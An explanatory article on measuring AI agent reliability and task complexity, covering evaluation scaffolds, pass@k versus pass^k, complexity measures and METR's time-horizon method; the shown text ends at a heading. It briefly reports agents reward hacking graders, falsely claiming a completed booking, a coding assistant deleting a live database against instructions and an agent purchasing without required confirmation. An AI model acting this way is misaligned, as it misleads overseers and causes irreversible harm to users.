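# Judging whether an AI agent is reliable enough to work on its own as tasks grow more complex

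## What it means to trust an AI agent with a task

An AI agent is a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that runs in a loop with tools and takes many actions towards a goal. When a customer complains about a faulty purchase, a chatbot writes a reply, while an agent can first look up the order, read the shop's returns policy and refund the money. Agents now write and test software, research questions on the web, deal with customers and operate desktop programs through the screen. For each job, someone has to decide whether a person should check the result before it takes effect. That decision depends on an estimate of how often, and how badly, the agent will fail. Most of the evidence for such estimates comes from tests.

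### From instruction to verdict

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer, played by a second language model. The agent has tools for confirming the customer's identity, reading the refund policy, issuing the refund and sending a confirmation.

The language model at the centre of the agent only produces text. The scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools and manages the loop, turns that text into actions. When the model writes a request to verify the customer's identity, the scaffold carries out the check and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then requests the policy, the scaffold fetches it, and the loop continues through the payment and the confirmation. A run is one complete attempt, from the opening complaint to the point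 where the agent stops. A test result applies to the model and scaffold together, so for testing purposes the same model in another scaffold is a different agent.

After the run, a grader decides whether the agent succeeded. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. In the refund test, a program checks the shop's records for a processed refund and a resolved ticket, and searches the log of the run for an identity check and a payment of no more than $100. A language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent explained the outcome clearly and showed some empathy. The agent's closing message is weak evidence of success, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic treats the state of the database as the outcome.

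One refund proves little, so testers run every agent they want to compare on a task suite, which is a fixed set of tasks. They also repeat each task, because a language model can produce different text from the same starting point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its process on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each new model, the staff choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small practice set. They then run the agent six independent times on each task in a larger set, for around a thousand runs in all. Reviewers check the runs that look like reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task as intended. The process takes at least a week or two.

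### Can it ever, does it usually, will it this time?

Most readers see the results of this work as a single number, the average success rate. Suppose two agents both score 60% on a suite of 100 tasks, with five runs per task. One is steady and solves the same 60 tasks on every run. The other is erratic and has a 60% chance of solving each task on each run. The erratic agent would solve about 99 tasks at least once but only about 8 on all five runs, while the steady agent would solve 60 by either measure.

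Real agents fall between these extremes. METR examined the results of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. These tasks are close to GPT-5's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. GPT-5 succeeded on all six runs for about a third of the tasks, failed on all six for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Succeeding on all six runs is a modest standard, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would do so slightly more than half the time.

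Whether average performance is the right measure depends on who is evaluating the agent and why. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities want to know whether an agent can ever complete a task. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes from that one success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone directs it to and it has a foothold in the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had drawn the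 same conclusion about that model from three successes in ten attempts. Other models have since succeeded in six and seven out of ten.

An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a 1% success rate looks like low capability, yet an attempt may cost so little that an attacker can afford several hundred. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them at 1% each give about a 95% chance of at least one success. This argument holds only if failures do the attacker little harm. They do none in the simulated network, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a network that people are watching, a failed attempt could expose the attacker, so a 10% success rate would be much less useful.

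People who read benchmarks, the published task suites developers use to compare models, mostly want to know whether an agent usually succeeds. The average success rate measures that well enough. It suits somebody choosing between two models, or a team with a thousand similar jobs and the staff to catch and redo the failures, but it doesn't show which jobs will fail.

Someone who delegates a task to an AI agent cares whether the next run succeeds, and may not see the result before it takes effect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approves it three times and refuses it twice. The three approvals don't help a passenger who is refused, and the airline may face a legal claim for treating identical cases differently. A test of reliability therefore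 has to show that the agent succeeds repeatedly. According to Anthropic, a test task can start out measuring "Can we do this at all?" and, once agents pass it nearly every time, measure "Can we still do this reliably?" Evaluators use pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k runs, for the first question and pass^k, the share solved in all k runs, for the second.

People now delegate tasks to AI agents often enough for researchers to study the failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted the problems they found in 163,487 Reddit posts about using agents into 23 categories, then asked 73 experienced users how common and severe such failures were. Companies seem to have become warier of agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on a survey of firms that deploy autonomous agents.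 In July 2026, 75% of respondents said their firms let agents make certain changes to live systems with only automated tests as a check, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. Such a large fall in one month may be partly due to differences in who answered the survey.

### Capability, reliability and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do on at least some attempts. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how predictable and limited its failures are. Autonomy is the range of actions it may take without a person approving or checking each one.

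A refund desk with two agents shows how capability, reliability and autonomy can differ within one agent. The first agent can untangle a disputed charge across three linked bookings, which few of the human staff can do, but on a second attempt at the same case it may well get the sum wrong. Because its capability is high but its reliability is low, the manager limits its autonomy by having a clerk approve each refund it drafts. The second agent handles only orders that the customer cancelled within a day. It gets those right every time, passes everything else to a clerk and works through the night unsupervised. Its capability is low, but its reliability and autonomy are high. The software would let the manager give the first agent the same autonomy, but its wrong sums would then go straight to customers.

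The manager in this example decides how much autonomy the agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is generally a decision of this kind, made by developers and separate from what the agent can do. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weaker one can work alone on simple, well-defined jobs. The paper's scale has five user roles, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches.

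Reliability is harder to define. In *New Paper*, a blog post on their reliability research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan start with the common idea of a reliable coworker as someone who gets the same thing right today and tomorrow, copes when conditions are poor, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix. They turn these qualities into four dimensions, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Aviation and nuclear engineering separated reliability from average performance decades ago. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and a reactor's protection system must respond identically every time conditions require a shutdown.

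Engineers also define reliability formally as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody has settled whether that counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests, websites and tools an agent will encounter, or keep the software and data around it from changing. Any reliability figure for an agent therefore applies only to the tasks and conditions of the test that produced it.

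Reliability needs to be judged separately from capability as long as agents make mistakes. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and predictable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that agents are still well short of perfect accuracy on realistic work. Even at 99% accuracy, whoever depends on the agent still needs to know whether the hundredth job ends in a misfiled document or a deleted archive. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the same researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as larger ones, although calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, generally improved with size. Two benchmarks with one scaffold each are too few to establish a general rule, but they do show that a more capable model is not necessarily more consistent.

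Failures of this kind have already happened outside tests. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without its user's required confirmation. Both agents could act before anyone could object, and their average performance had no effect on whether the owner could get the data or the money back.

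### Why complexity matters

A refund takes a handful of steps, while the simulated network attack takes 32, and each step is another chance to fail. An early mistake can also ruin the result even if every later step is correct. For example, an agent that opens the wrong order can then follow the refund policy perfectly and still pay the wrong person. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a five-step task 95% of the time and a 32-step task only 72% of the time. Real agents notice and correct some of their errors, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

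Longer work tends to be harder to check. A program can confirm a refund almost instantly, but Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a long research report's coverage is complete, and that the facts may change while the work is under way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI systems. METR's own researchers had to score the designs, and they considered none of them useful. That result is about capability, but the need for expert scoring also matters for delegation, because when only an expert can judge the work, checking it uses up part of the time the agent was supposed to save.

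The supply of long test tasks is also limited, because somebody has to invent each one, check that it works and, ideally, pay a skilled person to complete it so that its difficulty is known. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the organisation must build much longer ones as models improve. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. An update that November added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that bear on AI research as "getting harder to measure".

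## What makes a task complex

Longer tasks don't necessarily make a test harder, because length and difficulty often don't go together. Copying ten thousand addresses from one spreadsheet to another takes days but very little thought. Naming the second wife of a minor poet takes a second, but most people can't do it. Length is the amount of work in a task, counted in steps or time. Difficulty is how likely a particular person or agent is to fail. Complexity is how much someone has to keep track of during the task, and how much those things depend on one another and change along the way.

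### Definitions from the study of human work

In organisational research, Wood's *Task complexity* (1986) broke every task into products, required acts and information cues, which are the facts someone has to notice and use while acting. Component complexity grows with the number of distinct acts and cues. A returns policy with forty exceptions has more of it than a policy with two. *Influence of virtual reality and task complexity on digital health metrics* used the same idea to compare a hand-movement test with nine pegs against one with two. Coordinative complexity comes from the order and timing of the acts. For example, an agent cancelling three linked bookings may have to cancel the flight before the hotel will release its deposit. Dynamic complexity arises when the acts, the cues or the links between them change during the work, as when seats sell out while an agent is rebooking a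 passenger.

These dimensions describe a job's structure, and some hard jobs have little of it. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, a meta-analysis of experiments on holding people accountable, scores tasks zero or one on each of Wood's three dimensions. A forecasting tournament gets all three points, and judging interviews gets one, for coordination. Thinking up ideas for a new product gets none, although few people would call it easy.

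Campbell's 1988 review identifies four attributes that make a task complex: several possible ways to reach a result, several desired results, conflict between those results, and uncertainty about whether a given way will work. Finding a new flight for a stranded passenger can involve all four. Many flights would do, the passenger wants to pay little and arrive early, the cheap flight lands late, and the fast one depends on a 40-minute connection. The task has few steps, but someone has to weigh price against arrival time and the risk of a missed connection.

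Neither scheme predicts who will fail. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (Beckmann and Goode, 2017) treats complexity as a property of the task and the situation, and difficulty as dependent on the person attempting it. Beckmann and Goode compared how well 294 university students controlled four simulated systems by adjusting inputs to bring outputs to a target. The total numbers of variables and relationships were poor guides to how complex a system was. The largest number of dependencies for any one output was a more promising guide, because whoever controls that output has to consider all of them together.

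Beckmann and Goode also point out that prior knowledge can let people skip the reasoning a task was supposed to require, while a missing record of earlier decisions can make the task needlessly harder. Both problems also apply to agents. A model may have seen a similar puzzle in training, and a scaffold may discard tool results that the model needs ten steps later.

### Steps, and a dispute about puzzles

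The simplest measure of complexity used for AI is the number of steps a task requires, which can be counted exactly in puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

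In June 2025 a team at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues) published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. These models write out a chain of intermediate thoughts before they answer. The team gradually enlarged each puzzle. The models solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Many readers took the results as evidence that such models do not really reason.

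Replies appeared within days. The best known was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as co-author. He later explained that the piece had begun as a joke, but two of its points were serious. Models had to write out every move, so their answers to the largest puzzles ran into length limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, since six pairs of travellers cannot cross under the rules in a boat for three, and the grader had marked models wrong for not solving them. Several models could handle a tower of 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, when they were asked instead for a short program that would print the moves.

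*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. The system made separate calls to a small model for each move and chose the move by vote. An agent that can run code can solve a tower of any practical size with a few lines. The collapse was real for those models in that set-up, but it was not a fixed limit on the number of steps language models can complete.

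The number of steps is a good measure of complexity within one family of tasks, where every step is of the same kind, but a poor one for comparing different families. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing puzzle that takes 11. The tower repeats one simple pattern, while each crossing has to follow rules about who may be left with whom on both banks.

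The number of steps in a task also depends on who does it. METR finds that agents usually take fewer actions than people, partly because they often write a piece of code in one go where a person would write and revise it. An agent can also rename a thousand files with one command, while a person doing it by hand would need a thousand steps.

### Price and messiness

Using a job's price to measure its complexity would avoid the problem of counting, but price did not correlate with a model's success rate in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs worth a million dollars in all. Clients who pay more for a job presumably expect it to take more time or skill. One of the researchers behind the time-horizon measurements, who reports the result in a January 2026 note for METR, had expected price to be a decent stand-in for engineers' hours and still doesn't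 know why it wasn't.

Part of the reason may be that clients also pay for urgency and for the time a newcomer needs to learn an unfamiliar program, which an agent can read in minutes. Price is still the right figure for estimating how much money an agent could save.

In its original time-horizon paper, published in March 2025, METR also rated the "messiness" of tasks. It scored them on 16 properties, such as whether mistakes are irreversible, whether the surroundings change while the agent works and whether the agent has to look for information that nobody has supplied. Agents did worse on messier tasks. The ratings cover much of what Wood called dynamic complexity and Campbell called uncertainty. None of METR's test tasks had more than eight of the 16 properties, so the tests left out messier work such as writing a good research paper, which METR estimated would have at least nine.

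Messiness is a crude measure of difficulty because it gives every property the same weight and ignores how much thought the task needs. For example, finding a date for dinner that suits eight friends is messy by most of these standards, but people do it all the time.

### Scoring the abilities a task demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with a profile of scores, whereas steps, price and messiness each give a single number. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), scores a question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual the question is and how much there is to get through, which make it harder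 without demanding more ability. A written rubric with example questions describes each level.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Agreement between its scores and the consensus of five human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

The researchers then profile each model's abilities on the same scales. A model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that have no higher demand on any other scale. A small reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has demand levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those three scales, and the model answered 90.5% of the set correctly. Questions from the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad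 problems, have demand levels of around 4 or even 5, and the model answered 13.3% of them correctly.

It also scored slightly lower on the science benchmark GPQA (59.1%) than on the easy half of OlymMATH (61.8%). GPQA requires less reasoning but much more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. All of these benchmarks are supposed to test reasoning. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, suggests that studies disagree about whether AI can reason partly because their tests make such different demands, an explanation that fits the puzzle dispute.

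A profile is most useful if it predicts success on tasks the model hasn't tried. In the 2025 preprint of the work, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each of 15 models, using the 18 demand scores and a figure for how easily someone could guess the answer. They evaluated the predictors using AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

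| What the predictor had not seen | ADeLe scores | Fine-tuned language model | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The rubrics do no better than a fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but their advantage grows as tasks become less familiar. Even so, a score of 0.75 means the predictor puts a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. For o1, the strongest reasoning model in the study, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks.

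Microsoft's summary gives a more favorable figure, about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which measures ranking, not the share of correct predictions. The result is also limited because nearly all the test material consisted of single written questions. Few were at level 5 or above, and few required a model to act, see what happened and adapt. ADeLe has not yet been shown to predict the outcome of a long agent run.

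### Latent difficulty

Another approach ignores the content of the task and looks only at who succeeds. Latent difficulty is a task's difficulty inferred from which agents solve it. The method for inferring it, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each agent an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d* on the same scale:

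chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit of extra ability raises its chance of success to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

Suppose agent A solves a billing task on 73% of its runs and a migration task on 27%. The billing task is then one unit below A's ability and the migration task one unit above it, so the two tasks are two units apart. Agent B has tried only the billing task and solves it 88% of the time, which puts B two units above that task and level with the migration task. The model therefore predicts that B will complete the migration on about half its runs. With hundreds of tasks and dozens of agents, a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Only the gaps between the numbers have meaning, so the analyst can put zero anywhere.

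Estimates of latent difficulty can show where other measures, such as the time a skilled person needs, are poor guides to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted an extended Rasch model to results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but it barely rose between two minutes and half an hour. An agent therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from three-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although the length grows tenfold in both cases.

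The method does not explain why a task is hard, and it cannot estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has tried. If every agent fails a task, the results show only that it is harder than any task those agents can do. Zhou and colleagues object that its scores also depend on which systems and benchmarks were analyzed, so they quickly go out of date as new models arrive. ADeLe's demand scores do not change this way, because they are based on the question itself.

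The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They model a score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is a slope, which is steep when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible pairings, but the overlaps are enough to link an old model to a new one that never took the same test. Epoch then rescales the result. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers portray AI capability, the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them.

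Placing every AI model on a single scale assumes that capability is one quantity. Ho and colleagues say it isn't, but they kept the assumption for simplicity, and it held up fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their statistical model accounted for about 71% of the variation on average. Its errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

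The index is a limited guide to reliability because it uses each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings, such as how long the model may think. Since *D* describes a whole benchmark, the index also can't show which tasks within it an agent will get wrong.

### Two awkward tasks, and which measure to use

These measures can give different results for the same task. METR asks whether solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row is a thousand-hour task. It counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide up the problems and work without talking to each other. Solving all of them takes a thousand times as many steps as solving one, and would cost a thousand times as much. The task is no messier, and its reasoning levels on ADeLe's rubrics would stay the same, though its score for volume would rise.

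The latent difficulty of a set of a thousand problems depends on how it is graded. If each problem is marked separately, the difficulty is the same as for a single problem. If a pass requires all thousand answers to be right, an agent that solves 99.9% of such problems will pass only 37% of the time, and the set will look very hard although none of its problems is. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation, as when ten easy sums are marked as one question, and warn that it makes models look less able than they are. The 37% matters to a customer who needs every answer to be right, but it reflects how errors accumulate rather than how complex the mathematics is.

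METR doesn't regard finding one fact in ten million words as a long task either, since many readers, or many parallel calls to a model, could each search a part. This works only if a reader can recognise the fact without seeing the other parts. If the task is to find two clauses of a contract that contradict each other, the clauses may go to different readers, and neither will notice the contradiction. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Extra workers are little help with such a task, which in Wood's terms is high in coordinative and dynamic complexity.

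The choice of measure therefore depends on the decision it has to inform. A developer who wants to see how an agent performs as one kind of job gets bigger can count steps. Latent difficulty is the strongest choice for ranking agents or linking benchmarks that share few models, as long as enough agents have tried the tasks and some have succeeded. A manager about to give an agent an unfamiliar kind of work has no such results. A demand profile can indicate which ability is likely to fall short, and a messiness rating can show that the job is less tidy than the tests the agent passed, but neither gives a success rate that the manager could safely rely on without trial runs. Human time, the most widely used measure for agents, is easier to understand than any of these, but it can hide differences in what the work demands.

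## Measuring difficulty by human working time

METR's time horizon measures an agent by how long humans take to do the tasks that the agent completes on about half its runs. This is easier to understand than a score of 150 on a capability index, because most people know roughly how much work a two-hour job involves without having to study the measure. But the result depends on whom METR times, which attempts it counts and what curve it fits, and critics have questioned all three.

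### Timing people

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program grades each attempt. METR hires professionals to do the same tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

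METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt affects a task's human time less than it would with an ordinary average. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. If the slowest person took 16 hours instead, the geometric mean would rise to about 3 hours 10 minutes and the ordinary average to 6 hours 20 minutes.

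When nobody succeeds at a task, or too few people do to give a useful average, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks as having an expert's estimate instead of a proper measurement.

METR measures how long tasks take people who have no prior familiarity with them. A programmer who has maintained a piece of software for years could finish many of these tasks sooner, because they know where things are and what has gone wrong before. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

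### From runs to a horizon

Each agent attempts each task about six times. For every run, METR then has the task's human time and a success or a failure, and it fits a logistic curve to these results. This is the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of latent difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and the slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, whatever the slope. The odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) are (*t* / *h*)^*β*, so each doubling of human time multiplies those odds by 2^*β*.

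The 228 tasks in METR's early 2026 suite belong to 79 families, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. When METR fits the curve, it therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

To find the horizon at any other success rate *p*, set the chance of success to *p* and solve for *t*:

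*p*-horizon = *h* (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). For *p* = 0.8, the term 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25, so 25 = 137 × 0.25^(1/*β*), which makes *β* about 0.81. Each doubling of human time therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of failure by nearly 1.8. With this *β* and *h* = 137 minutes, the curve gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task, 66% for a one-hour task and 26% for an eight-hour one.

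Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the length of tasks this agent can handle to less than a fifth, and requiring 90% would cut it to about nine minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 80% horizon is also less of a separate measurement than it looks. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that a curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit short and long tasks separately. If an agent gets better at the longest tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and can drop below 80% earlier. Suppose GPT-5's 50% horizon had risen to 160 minutes while its slope had fallen to 0.7. The formula would then give an 80% horizon of 22 minutes, three minutes shorter than before, even though the agent had got no worse at any task. METR knows of more flexible curves that would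 avoid this, but it wanted a method that was easy to understand, and it had treated the 80% figure as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) makes the more serious complaint that METR's figures overstate what agents can do at 80% success by about a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and Moss argues that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty. For example, an agent might complete a typical 25-minute task 80% of the time. If half of all 25-minute tasks are two units easier than this on the Rasch scale and half are two units harder, the agent will succeed on 97% of its runs at the easy ones but only 35% at the hard ones, for an average of 66%. The hard tasks lower its average far more than the easy ones raise it, because 80% is already close to the maximum.

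The effect is real, but a tenfold error seems doubtful for recent agents. METR fits its curve to runs on both easy and hard tasks, so the curve should already reflect much of this averaging. One of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models gives every task its own difficulty and then averages over tasks of the same length, which is roughly what Moss asks for. For the strongest agents, the resulting curve is almost the same as an ordinary logistic curve. Still, someone delegating a 25-minute task would want to know whether it is one of the hard ones, and they can't learn that from a curve based on length alone.

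### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so one with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon. Another agent could run unattended for three days and still have a horizon of ten minutes, if it usually failed at tasks that would take a person longer than that. According to MIT Technology Review, whose report Newsroom America relayed, people often misinterpreted METR's original chart because its measures are complicated.

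Much of the uncertainty in a 50% horizon is about which tasks an agent can do, and less is about luck on a particular run, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent has an even chance at every two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often all of an agent's runs at a task ended the same way, in success or in failure. If each run were an independent draw with the probability given by the fitted curve, about 60% of these sets of runs would be unanimous, but 83% were.

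An agent with an eight-hour horizon may still be unable to do a professional's daily work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a definite test of success, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can grade.

### The trend since 2019

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the strongest models and had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizons of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity by a fixed date, but steady doubling fit the data much better. Moss has since argued that METR's data are not enough to determine the shape of the growth.

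In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also fixed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. It then retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The table gives some of the results, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

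| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its own results, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals show how much a horizon might have changed if METR had written a different set of tasks. The additional long tasks made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 much more precise, but its interval still runs from under three hours to more than twelve.

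The new suite made progress look faster because the older models' horizons mostly fell and the newer ones' rose. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. At a doubling time of 89 days, horizons would grow about seventeenfold in a year. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR reused its old measurements for the earliest models. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The measured rate of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR has available.

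METR also moved the tests to different software for running agents, which had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, the move raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. Both changes are well within the intervals.

In March, METR also corrected a mistake with regularization, a technique that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that the correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less.

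By then the suite was running out of tasks that the best agents couldn't do. The point where a logistic curve falls to 50% success is hard to locate if the agent's success rate rarely drops that low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered that guess much too low.

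In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The result is better evidence that the model had reached the upper limit of the task suite than of how far its abilities extended past that limit.

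The November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks to the measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at the end of 2025, so a year of this growth would bring horizons to about 50 hours, which is roughly consistent with the reported working week.

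The doubling time in METR's original chart was seven months. Some press accounts, including Newsroom America's, give it as four months, which is close to the later estimate for models released since 2023.

If the slope were the same as GPT-5's in 2025, an agent with a 40-hour horizon (one working week) at 50% success would have a horizon of about seven hours at 80%. This is only an illustration, since the slope differs between agents and the newest tasks may change it.

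### How much the human times can be wrong

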